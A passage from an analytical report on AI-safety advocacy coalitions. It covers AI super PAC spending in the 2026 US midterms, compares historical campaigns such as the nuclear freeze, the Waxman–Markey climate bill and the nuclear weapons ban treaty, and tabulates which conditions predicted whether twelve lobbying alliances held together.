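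| Tomorrow Together | Stronger rules | $6.5 million | Opposing six Republican members of Congress |

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores.

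Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future could say that its target had lost, while Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that all the money had drawn attention to AI. Neither claim shows how the money affected the vote. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start, so Bores might have lost by as much without the money.

Leading the Future was more cautious after that. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, while its network had last reported $34 million in cash. AI super PACs put just 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races and the rest into primaries and safe seats. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

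In November, Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped them in important races and that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), those super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

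That is an overstatement. It was a good year for Democrats, so many Republicans backed by industry money would have lost even without that money, and voters angry about data centres do not necessarily support audits of frontier models. Tomorrow Together published polls from four swing districts in which voters cared more about attempts to block state AI laws than about data centres, but it had commissioned the polls to support advertisements attacking Republicans for their 2025 vote on the state-law ban.

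The results are better evidence against the fear that industry money can end the career of anyone who regulates AI. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, has a reputation for being able to end careers this way, and Leicht says campaign operatives defended the spending on Bores partly as a way to keep Leading the Future from gaining the same reputation. Even if the money did little for Bores, it may have reassured other legislators that someone would help them.

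### What the money did to the alliance

Money can hold allies together, as union funding did for the Wisconsin alliance of unions and environmentalists. Public First's conservative project paid for outreach to Republicans that groups on the left could not easily do themselves.

Leicht complains that a handful of organisations in Washington dominate AI safety advocacy and share a plan he dislikes, which is to protect state laws, keep the broad alliance of 2025 and wait for a better federal deal. If he is right, concentrated funding helped produce a common strategy. But Encode, AVERI and ARI still reacted differently to the FRONTIER Act. Unions and children's groups had their own reasons to oppose preemption, so Public First's money can hardly explain their opposition.

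The money also did not stop recipients from criticising the donor. Hashim names Bores among the critics of Anthropic's draft, although Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, had spent heavily to elect him. Bores had already lost by then, so he risked less by speaking out than he would have in May. If a group quietly softened a press release to please a donor, it would also leave no evidence. Public dissent can therefore rule out complete control by a donor, but not lesser influence.

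Leading the Future raised its first $100 million and chose Bores as a target before Anthropic gave anything to Public First Action, so industry donors did not need safety money to provoke them. Safety money may still have enlarged the fight. Leicht says the result frightened politicians, with congressional leaders encouraging members to avoid taking any position on AI and some candidates refusing to discuss it.

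The charge of company influence is better supported. Just before the New York primary, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) described the election spending as a reflection of divisions within the AI industry. That description makes advocates for safety rules look like one company's allies in a commercial dispute. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A year later, the Center for AI Safety and its cosigners made a similar accusation from the safety side, so any group that takes Anthropic's money now has to answer both.

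Campaign spending also threatens the alliance's claim to be nonpartisan. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $2.5 million against Republican Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Both had been among the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban on state laws. A Republican deciding whether to join the next blocking coalition may notice that joining the last one did not protect those two senators.

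### One funding channel or many

Leicht wrote *The Flood* in the summer of 2026, when employees of AI companies were about to become rich from share sales. He expects many of them to spend money on AI policy, and he wants it to go through many independent organisations because the donors disagree with each other. Some want companies to keep their best models in-house, while others think public release makes AI safer. They also include both Republicans and Democrats. If there are only a few groups to give to, he argues, donors must fund policies they consider second-best or keep their money.

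Leicht also thinks politicians need messengers they can trust. A candidate on the right might listen to a donor who worries about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to warn about AI but avoid anyone connected to an AI lab. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate requires supporters who can explain it to very different voters. Leicht cites ARI's adverts against Lori Trahan as an example of what happens without such messengers. A politician who tries a new compromise may conclude that doing so leads to adverts against them.

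Leicht also argues that concentrated spending is easier to attack. Opponents can identify one cluster of donors, raise money against it and offset its efforts for a fraction of the cost. More spending through the same cluster brings more opposition. Once a group has enough money to persuade some politicians to care about safety, he expects further money to achieve much less, because a hard election remains difficult to win however much the group spends.

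Leicht's evidence for that last point is weaker than it looks. He cites "19 million dollars for a charismatic safety champion" in New York, but the $21.3 million in The Intercept's analysis includes spending against Bores. Unless other donors made up the difference, Leicht's figure must include some of the opposition's money. If large sums on opposing sides partly cancelled each other out, we could infer little about what either could have achieved alone.

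Leicht fairly presents the case for concentration. Its supporters say that Democrats will lead on regulating technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority while fighting unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. They conclude that donors should fund one disciplined strategy that keeps the support of unions and child-safety groups. The Democratic victory in November strengthens this argument in the House. It helps less in the Senate, where an AI bill would still need Republican votes, or with a Republican president who can veto the bill.

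Bargaining provides another argument for concentration. A sponsor needs only one credible safety group's endorsement to call a bill safe. With a dozen groups available, the sponsor can go to whichever asks for least, and the stricter ones lose their leverage. Bullock's worry that auditors would compete by being lenient applies to advocates as well. Anthropic, a company known for safety, showed how this could happen when its draft offered terms that most safety groups rejected. Leicht might reply that having many groups also lets a good compromise survive one group's veto, as he thinks the June draft deserved to. Which danger is greater depends on whether safety groups have lately been too quick to refuse deals or to accept them.

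More organisations would not necessarily mean fewer contests between opposing groups. The Guardrails Alliance was new and separate, but it chose its races because Leading the Future was backing someone in them. It also shared Public First's general aims, so it does not provide the variety Leicht has in mind. A conservative group that wanted strict security at the frontier and few rules elsewhere would be a better test of his idea, though he admits that building one takes time, experienced staff and a willingness to let them choose their own tactics.

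Even then, much of the money would come from the same source. Employees who take Bengio's advice and leave may keep their shares, so their donations would still depend on how well their former companies do. A union or left-wing candidate that avoids AI money would have much the same reason to refuse it from ten organisations as from one.

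## Three earlier campaigns: the nuclear freeze, the US climate bill and the nuclear weapons ban

The campaigns for the nuclear freeze, the 2009 US climate bill and the treaty banning nuclear weapons all tried to make governments restrain a large-scale risk, and all are old enough to judge. They ended differently, and the strength of their coalitions explains only part of the difference.

| | Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | US climate bill, 2009–10 | Nuclear weapons ban, 2007–17 |
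|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A joint US–Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons | A falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions | A treaty outlawing nuclear weapons |
| Alliance | Held until 1983, then narrowed | Split among environmental groups; some companies left | Held |
| Got what it asked for | No | No | Yes |
| Effect on risk | Arms cuts followed, for disputed reasons | No law to judge | Disputed; no nuclear-armed state has joined |

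### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, urged peace groups that wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons to demand that the Soviet Union stop too. She predicted that most Americans would then agree. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how quickly the idea spread. Nearly a million people rallied for it in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. By late 1983 more than 370 city councils, most large religious bodies and the AFL-CIO had endorsed it. In polls from 1982 and 1983, about 72% of Americans supported a freeze.

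People could support a freeze for different reasons. Forsberg saw it as a first step towards deep cuts, but a town council could support it just to stop the arms race getting worse. The timing was also good. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* reports that 70% of Americans told Gallup in September 1981 that nuclear war was a real possibility. President Reagan had been slow to propose arms talks, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) thought this left a void that freeze supporters tried to fill.

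Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that movements grow around demands that fit on a placard and often falter over the details. In Congress, the freeze resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 in 15 months, according to David Cortright, who then ran the disarmament group SANE. The version the House passed in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, left negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. One clause, summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, let the United States keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Reagan's supporters also won an amendment, by 221 votes to 203, that would end a freeze if arms cuts did not follow within a set time. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that both sides claimed victory.

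The resolution was not binding, and Representative Leon Panetta told both hawks and doves that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". A week later, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that November.

The alliance did not split over this text, probably because it required so little. The freeze began as a fairly precise demand that Congress made vague, while the AI statements of 2023 and 2025 were vague from the start and left the precise wording for later. In both cases, a politician could support a popular cause without giving anything up.

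### Arms-control offers and the end of the freeze

The Reagan administration also made offers. In November 1981 Reagan proposed to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its equivalents. According to the History News Network, a State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor that evening, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners." Talks on long-range weapons began in 1982. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles, which Maar thinks took away the movement's momentum.

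Meyer attributes the decline to people no longer mobilising once the government seems able to manage the problem, even if it has not solved it. A simple demand then becomes less urgent and a diverse coalition harder to maintain. In an earlier article, *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) argues that American government gives dissenters many places to take part, often only ritually, and that this fragments and absorbs them.

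The polls fit this account if it is about how urgent the freeze seemed, not how many people agreed with it. Approval of the freeze did not fall between 1982 and 1983, and Cortright puts it at 70% or more as the 1984 election approached. But press coverage dropped quickly after 1983, and the mass campaign shrank. Reagan won re-election while presenting himself as a man of peace.

Hogan is more sceptical in *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign*. He considers the campaign a media success but a policy failure, and finds a wide gap between the myth and the reality of public opinion on the freeze. If support was shallow from the start, it could have faded without any offer from the government. But Cortright reports that membership of SANE and similar groups peaked in 1986, years after the first offers. Committed supporters seem to have moved into professional lobbying while the wider public lost interest,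 a pattern compatible with both Meyer's and Hogan's accounts.

Historians also disagree about what the movement achieved. Wittner says it had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, when the superpowers were cutting their arsenals, but that outcome depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) used statistics and case studies to show that protest contributed significantly to American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. This is good evidence that protesters helped bring their government into negotiations, but weaker evidence that they caused the agreements that followed.

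The campaign against the MX missile had clearer results. The original plan was to move 200 missiles around a vast area of Utah and Nevada. A blocking coalition of ranchers, Native American communities, taxpayer groups, environmentalists and the Mormon Church, with many separate motives, helped stop it. Lobbyists then spent years persuading Congress to cut the number of missiles, which ended at 50. During that time, Representative Al Gore, Senator William Cohen and others offered to vote for the missile if Reagan took arms talks more seriously. Disarmament groups rejected this trade, but the legislators made it anyway, and the administration adopted a more flexible negotiating position. Talks still stayed mostly deadlocked until Gorbachev took power.

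Opponents also looked for issues that might divide the movement. Maar found an unsigned memo from December 1982 that recommended using Reagan's opposition to abortion to weaken Catholic bishops' support for the freeze. The tactic doesn't seem to have worked. The following May, the bishops voted 238 to 9 for a letter calling for a halt to the arms race. They cared deeply about abortion, but supporting the freeze did not require them to compromise on it. Preemption is more likely to divide AI allies, because the conflict is in the bill itself.

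The freeze's bilateral demand is its most useful part for AI campaigners. They can answer the objection that one side would fall behind by calling for a pause that binds American and Chinese developers equally. Government offers could also reduce the pressure for an AI law, as the White House accord of September 2026 may have done. Verification is harder to copy, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is training. The freeze also targeted weapons that governments bought and almost nobody used, whereas private companies sell AI to people who rely on it every day.

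### The US Climate Action Partnership and the Waxman–Markey bill

In 2007 the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) set out to negotiate a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time and lets companies trade permits to emit. USCAP brought together more than two dozen chief executives and the leaders of large environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members paid $100,000 a year. They published a detailed plan in January 2009.

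The companies accepted a cap on emissions, and the environmental groups accepted that polluters would get free permits and could pay for emission cuts elsewhere (offsets) instead of making their own. Both sides expected the companies to bring Republican votes, which the bill needed because Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to oppose it.

Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, both Democrats, put much of this into a bill. The bill would also have suspended state cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 and stopped the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from using several of its Clean Air Act powers against greenhouse gases. A Senate draft in May 2010 would have ended the state trading programmes permanently. Both texts would have given up existing powers in exchange for a new federal system, much as the AI bills of 2026 offered safety rules in exchange for preemption.

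The National Wildlife Federation left USCAP in early 2009. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed the House bill because they thought its limits were too weak and its concessions to industry too generous, and because it would have taken powers from the EPA. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212.

In the Senate, the bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Earlier cap-and-trade bills had won 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008. Supporters claimed that six absent senators would also have voted yes in 2008, but that would have brought the total to only 54, still short of 60. Republicans who had once backed the idea, such as John McCain, withdrew their support, and Tea Party protesters confronted Democrats who supported it. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP in February 2010. That April a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made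 it harder to win over senators from oil states with concessions on drilling. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on the bill in July without a vote.

### Skocpol's diagnosis and the replies

In the best-known explanation, *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that USCAP spent its effort on insider bargaining after the Republican Party had become too hostile to bargain with. Business leaders could no longer deliver Republican votes because conservative activists and donors had more influence over the party.

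She also thinks the bargain favored the companies. A company could help write the bill inside USCAP while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had to defend whatever they had agreed to, and they needed a law more than the companies did. They therefore kept conceding free permits and offsets, and had no other strategy when the companies' influence proved too weak.

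Skocpol compares this with Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and community groups that campaigned for President Obama's health law. HCAN spent $47 million over two years, much of it on local networks that could press members of Congress in their own districts. Climate campaigners spent more, but mostly on television advertisements with general messages about jobs and clean energy. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Freeze activists in California had similarly complained in 1982 that a wealthy supporter's expensive advertising campaign won a referendum but built few local networks.

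HCAN also had to choose between accepting a deal and holding out for more. It demanded a public insurance plan for most of the campaign, dropped the demand in the final weeks when the plan could not pass, and kept pushing for the rest of the law. Members had agreed on common principles early, which may have made it easier to drop the demand. A safety group could likewise demand a federal floor and drop it if it could not pass, but only if its allies also thought the remaining bill was worth having.

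Skocpol's report angered some environmentalists. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, she complained of attacks by Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, and said she had named Republican extremism as the problem and had hardly used the word "blame". Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees with her about the Republicans but criticizes the environmental groups less, because few people in Washington had foreseen how far the party would move.

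The comparison with health care is the weakest part of her argument. Democrats passed the health law without any Republican votes, so a network that put pressure on Democrats could make a difference. The climate bill needed votes from Republicans or from Democrats whose states depended on coal. Skocpol herself calls its defeat "quite unsurprising" given the Senate's rules and regional divisions. Better organising might have persuaded a few senators, but probably not enough to pass the bill in 2010. Her advice makes more sense as a plan for the next decade than as an explanation of how the bill could have passed.

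Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, objected to the focus on passing a bill. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, he argues that half a health law still helps people, but a small price on carbon might come too late to do much about warming. An AI coalition could likewise succeed without reducing risk. A weak law can still be useful, though, because a later Congress can strengthen it. Skocpol makes this point about the health law, which gave reformers a framework to build on.

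After the bill failed, states and the EPA kept the powers it would have limited. California started its own trading programme, and the EPA wrote rules for power plants, though the Supreme Court blocked the main one in 2016. Congress did not pass a climate law on a comparable scale until 2022, and that law relied on subsidies instead of a cap. People who opposed preemption in 2009 can cite California's programme as evidence that keeping state powers was useful, while those who supported the deal can cite the twelve-year wait for a federal law.

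AI safety groups should take the lopsided bargain seriously, because AI companies can also support more than one side. OpenAI backed the Illinois audit law while its president helped fund Leading the Future. A group that helps a company write a bill should know what it will do if the company then lobbies for something weaker. The climate bill and AI rules are less alike in their costs. Opponents told families that the climate bill would raise their energy bills by as much as $3,100 a year. Rules for frontier models fall on a few very rich companies, so this kind of attack would be less convincing. The parties are also less divided on AI than they were on climate by 2010, so advocates have a better chance of finding the Republican votes that USCAP never found.

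### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), launched in 2007, at first wanted a convention requiring nuclear-armed states to dismantle their arsenals under inspection, which was impossible without those states' agreement. By 2013 ICAN was concentrating on a simpler demand, a treaty that other countries could adopt to make nuclear weapons illegal even if the nuclear-armed states did not join.

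Several hundred organisations in about 100 countries supported the campaign, including doctors, religious groups and survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. They worked with sympathetic governments, among them Austria, Mexico and Norway, which hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. In July 2017, at a United Nations conference, 122 countries voted for the treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty came into force in January 2021.

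ICAN stayed united in support of a proposal, which seems to contradict the prediction that alliances hold better against a proposal than for one, but several things made its task easier. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, so nobody offered ICAN a cut of a few hundred warheads in return for dropping the ban. The conference could decide by vote, so no single government had a veto. The treaty also left most of the hard questions about verifying disarmament for later. ICAN's members therefore agreed on a binding text without facing the kind of offer that divides the groups in the two-issue model.

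None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear weapons ban. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. Meyer counts about 12,000 nuclear weapons in the nine states' arsenals.

Supporters reply that a ban can change behaviour by making a weapon disreputable, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Supporters often cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined it but barely used such mines for decades. The argument's limits became clearer in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the treaty because they feared Russia. Stigma seems to work best when a country does not think it badly needs the weapon.

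A ban on superintelligence could end up in the same position, with many signatories but none of the countries where the leading companies work. But countries without frontier developers have more influence over AI than most non-nuclear states have over warheads. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and most are made in Taiwan. A few such governments could slow AI development by restricting supplies. The Netherlands and Taiwan might not want to, since both depend on American military protection, and NATO membership was a large part of why the Netherlands opposed the nuclear treaty. Governments may also find it easier to give up superintelligence than nuclear weapons because it doesn't exist yet, although companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their plans to build it.

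### Choosing precedents after the fact

USCAP's strategy came from the effort to reduce acid rain in 1990, when the Environmental Defense Fund worked with a power company executive and a Republican White House on emissions trading. Emissions trading cut pollution at a lower cost than expected, and many environmentalists concluded that business partners and a market mechanism would win Republican votes again. The policy design carried over reasonably well, but the Republican Party had changed, and they could not have learned from the acid rain case how much their plan depended on that party.

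Someone who already has a strategy can usually find a case that supports it. An advocate of compromise could cite acid rain, and a pessimist could cite the climate bill. An advocate of a complete ban could cite the 1995 agreement against blinding laser weapons, which the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined.

With only three cases, coincidences are also common. Suppose one campaign succeeded and two failed, and a researcher compares them on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether companies took part or whether the demand was simple. If a coin toss decided each feature for each campaign, the success would have a one in four chance of differing from both failures on any given feature. The chance of this happening on at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, so the researcher would very likely find a "lesson" even if none of the features mattered.

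Whether the freeze counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. By November 1984 it had lost in the Senate and at the presidential election. By 1991 the superpowers were signing deep arms cuts, and some of the same activists could claim a victory. Meyer warns that accounts of social movements reduce long campaigns to simple stories, and that activists and scholars bring their own commitments to the evidence.

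A fairer method is to choose cases by their conditions before looking at how they ended. To judge the AI offers of 2026, a researcher could list every recent federal bill that offered a national standard in exchange for limits on state law, then count how many passed and how often groups that refused the trade later got better terms. These three campaigns cannot provide such a count because they were chosen for their known and different outcomes.

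## Which conditions predict joint action: comparing the cases

The table covers twelve campaigns over a bill or treaty, with the 2023 extinction statement for comparison. Asking the same questions about every campaign makes it harder to pick only the precedents that suit an argument. "Cost" means how much of its own priority a member had to give up to support the common position. A "splitting offer" would give some members what they want by taking away what others value most. "Salience" is a rough judgement of how many organisations were lobbying.

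| Case | Aim | Breadth | Cost to members | Side payments | Splitting offer | Salience | Stability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Statement | Scientists, companies | None | None | None | High | Held at signing, later split | No law sought |
| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | Enacting | Safety and rights groups | Low | None | None made to advocates | High | Ran in parallel | Passed, with gaps |
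| EU Digital Omnibus, 2025–26 | Blocking | Rights groups, unions | None | None | None known | Medium | Held | Delays passed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Enacting | Safety and economic groups, actors | None | Public computing plan | None | High | Held | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Enacting | Safety groups, unions, civil society | Low | Public computing plan | None | Medium | Held | Passed, weakened |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Enacting | Poorly documented | Low | None known | None | Medium | Held | Passed, weakened |
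| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Enacting | Safety groups, some AI companies | Low | None known | None | Medium | Held | Passed, with audits |
| State-law ban, July 2025 | Blocking | Very broad | None | Weak exemptions for children and artists | Attempted | High by the end | Held | Ban removed |
| Defence bill, December 2025 | Blocking | Very broad | None | Whistleblower protection | Yes, to one group | High | Held | Ban dropped |
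| Federal safety bills, 2026 | Enacting | Broad | High | Layoff notices in one draft | Yes | High | Split in part | No vote |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Enacting | Very broad | None | None | None | High | Held, then narrowed | Failed |
| US climate bill, 2009–10 | Enacting | Companies, green groups | High | Free permits, offsets | Yes | High | Split | Failed |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2007–17 | Enacting | Broad | None | None | None | Low | Held | Treaty adopted |

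Eight of the twelve alliances held, and six of those eight won, meaning their text passed or the bill they opposed failed. Among the other four, only the groups working on the EU AI Act got a law. But a modest demand is easier both to agree on and to pass, so stability may not have caused the success.

Dodyk (2024) notes in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* that early studies of lobbying found that working in a coalition either made no difference to success or was associated with less success. Later studies found benefits only under particular conditions.

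Dodyk also shows how a united front could produce worse policy. In his mathematical model, two groups can each spend resources investigating a proposal's quality before lobbying an official. If they lobby separately, they compete for approval and have to reveal what they found. If they unite behind one proposal, they can hide bad findings, because the official can't tell whether they hid something or never looked. They do this when their interests differ moderately and the official has only a weak alternative to the proposal. If the alternative is strong, they have to pool their evidence, and the official is better off. The result is theoretical, but a Congress with no AI rules to fall back on may have only a weak alternative. A company and a safety group that jointly proposed an audit scheme might then both keep quiet about its flaws.

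### Beliefs, aims and working ties

Shared core beliefs predict joint action poorly. The allies who fought the 2025 ban on state AI laws shared few core beliefs, yet they held together twice. SB 1047's three sponsors wanted the bill for different reasons and kept supporting it through every amendment. But in 2026, Encode, ARI and the auditing institute AVERI reacted differently to the same bill, even though all three wanted strong outside checks on frontier models. The campaign to ban nuclear weapons is the best evidence that shared beliefs do predict joint action, although nobody made its members an offer that would have tested them.

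Safety and ethics researchers may also be closer in their beliefs than their public quarrels suggest. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". But it also cites a late 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, conducted before any of the open letters. Of those researchers, 58% considered artificial general intelligence a concern, and 36% thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible.

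*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attributes the divide between the two fields to disputes over whether extinction risk distracts from present harm and whether the recommendations of AI ethics are workable. It finds common ground in their technical work, for example between ethicists' demands for accountability and safety researchers' attempts to supervise complex systems. It also treats broad support for the 2023 pause as evidence of a shared critique. This overstates the agreement, since the ethics researchers whose paper the pause letter cited had rejected the letter.

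The twelve cases are only weak evidence that a blocking aim is a better predictor. All three blocking coalitions held, but so did five of the nine enacting coalitions. If eight of the twelve were going to hold whatever their aim, and chance decided which three were blocking coalitions, all three would hold about a quarter of the time. The Digital Omnibus also shows that a blocking coalition can hold and still lose.

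Working ties seem to affect who joins more than who stays. Van Dyke and Amos describe research finding that earlier collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war. Groups that work on several issues also join coalitions more readily. Encode and ARI both work on several issues, and both helped lead the 2025 campaign. However, after a year of working together, the 2025 allies did not agree on how to respond to the FRONTIER Act. Some of the companies and environmental groups in the climate partnership also left, even though they had negotiated together for two years. Heaney and Leifeld argue that close networks may lead members to contribute more to a coalition, but this doesn't mean that members will accept a loss.

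Advice on coalition-building mostly concerns the coalition itself. Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) lists ten conditions, including shared goals, good governance, adequate resources, diverse members and shared power. These may well determine whether a coalition can function from day to day, but none of them covers what opponents or legislators offer the coalition, which seems to have mattered more in these cases.

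### What the demand costs each member

Of the conditions in the table, what an alliance had to give up to win its demand is the one most closely associated with whether it split. The climate bill and the 2026 AI bills both offered new federal rules in exchange for state powers, and both divided their alliances. None of the other ten alliances split.

The defence bill is a partial exception. Whistleblower advocates refused to accept preemption in return for federal protections, so their alliance survived a splitting offer. Three campaigns therefore had such an offer, and two of them split. If the two splits had occurred at random among the twelve campaigns, the chance of both occurring in those three would be 3 in 66, or just under 5%.

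Groups don't split over a demand that requires no sacrifice from them, but that isn't enough to make them work together. The two European camps, for example, ran largely separate campaigns. A group will spend staff time on an ally's problem only if it has something to gain.

Side payments worked best for partners who were losing nothing. California's plan for a public computing cluster gave Economic Security California Action an extra reason to support a bill it already liked. Side payments worked less well when sponsors used them to compensate partners for losses. The Service Employees International Union opposed the June 2026 draft despite the draft's provisions on layoff notices, and free permits didn't keep BP or ConocoPhillips in the climate partnership.

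### Salience and the hope of better terms

Lobbying studies disagree about when diverse coalitions succeed. Junk found that they did better on issues that attracted many lobbyists than on issues that attracted few. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) studied nearly 350 rules proposed by American federal agencies and found that coalitions had more influence on rules that drew little attention. Agencies favoured coalitions that included different kinds of organisation, but not those that were bipartisan or dominated by business.

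The two results may both be right, because they concern different decision-makers. An agency official writing a technical rule may care more about the quality of a comment, and less about how many groups are watching, than an elected politician would. If so, safety groups would need different alliances for passing a law and for influencing the agency that carries it out. New York's new AI office, which can write further rules, will be an early test of this.

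The AI and disarmament cases give Junk's finding little support. Among campaigns over a text, the alliance won three of the seven high-salience ones (the fights over the EU Act and both attempts to ban state laws) and four of the five quieter ones. Much of this difference probably reflects what was demanded. For example, SB 53 was quieter than SB 1047 partly because it required less of companies.

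The prospect of better terms can keep allies together because they don't have to choose between accepting the current offer and siding with allies who reject it. In September 2026, Encode and Public Knowledge praised the FRONTIER Act and still joined a letter that asked for more. The hope of better terms also fits the main safety groups' decision, which Leicht criticises, to stay with the broad alliance of 2025, since a group that expects a better offer loses little by standing with allies who reject the current one.

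SB 53's sponsors also hoped for more later, and their coalition held too. They accepted a weak law and kept asking for audits elsewhere, which they could do because SB 53 left other states free to go further, as Illinois did. A permanent federal ceiling would have stopped states from going further, so in 2026 groups had to choose between accepting the deal and keeping the chance of a better state law. A coalition's patient and impatient members can agree when they can take a small gain without giving up the chance of a larger one.

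### Predictions that fail

The advocacy coalition framework predicts that allies will agree on the policy core and differ on details. The 2025 alliance showed almost the opposite pattern, since its members shared one narrow demand but agreed on little else about AI. A defender of the framework could call this a temporary alliance rather than a true advocacy coalition, but that distinction would also exclude most of the alliances that have influenced AI law.

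The framework also expects groups with a cause to be more constrained than groups with material interests. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy and Politics, 2026) found instead that both may be constrained on beliefs that match their own motives and more flexible on those that match other people's. This fits the AI cases better. Safety groups bargained over penalties and agencies, while the Service Employees International Union, which has obvious material interests, wouldn't trade state authority for workplace benefits.

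The two-issue model predicted where the 2026 alliance would come under strain, but not exactly which groups would change position. The narrower preemption clause explains why Public Knowledge became more favorable to the FRONTIER Act before ARI did. It is harder to explain why safety groups with similar priorities differed. They may have had different expectations about enforcement or the next offer, but anyone can make the model fit almost any result by adjusting those expectations afterwards.

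The cases better support the prediction that coalitions can survive concessions on penalties and new agencies. SB 1047 kept all its sponsors after amendments weakened its penalties and removed a planned agency, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost no known ally over similar concessions. However, the prediction that concessions about who may regulate drive allies away needs a qualification. SB 53 stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and none of its supporters visibly objected. Allies seem to divide over who regulates only when some of them have won something from the regulator that would lose power.

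Nobody can yet say whether the 2025 alliance would have weakened once the threat passed, because the threat kept returning. The prediction about radical flanks has had one test. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public online forum over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Seven months later the Center for AI Safety still published a statement that three PauseAI leaders had signed. The attack evidently didn't lead every group to shun PauseAI, though some may have kept their distance without announcing it.

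### Limits of the comparison

The twelve cases are not independent. SB 1047's veto led to SB 53, whose text New York and Illinois then borrowed, and the same allies fought both attempts to ban state laws in 2025. If the four state bills count as one case and the two bans as another, eight cases remain. The probability that both splits would occur by chance in the three cases with a splitting offer then rises from under 5% to about 11%. Counting the Blackburn–Cruz compromise as a real offer would also weaken the original twelve-case result, raising that probability to about 9%.

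Those figures still overstate how well the conditions predict the outcomes, because the person assigning the codes already knows how each case ended. Coders are more likely to call an offer serious if they know the alliance split after it. A better test would have two people code the offers from the bill texts alone, without knowing the outcome. There are also far too few cases to compare many conditions together. Ten yes-or-no conditions, as in the Public Welfare Foundation's list, have 1,024 possible combinations.

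The sample is also likely to be missing alliances that fell apart before anyone drafted a bill, because researchers and journalists write about bills that came close to passing. Including those failures would probably make differences in beliefs look more important, since groups that couldn't agree on a first draft never got far enough to receive an offer.

Even when groups take public positions, the records of those positions can be unreliable. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) uses a list of SB 1047's supporters and opponents to show that the split didn't follow traditional lines. The list counts OpenAI as a supporter, although it opposed the bill, and also Anthropic, which never asked the governor to sign it. Private disagreement is even harder to detect, so for the RAISE Act and SB 315, "held" means only that no defection became public.

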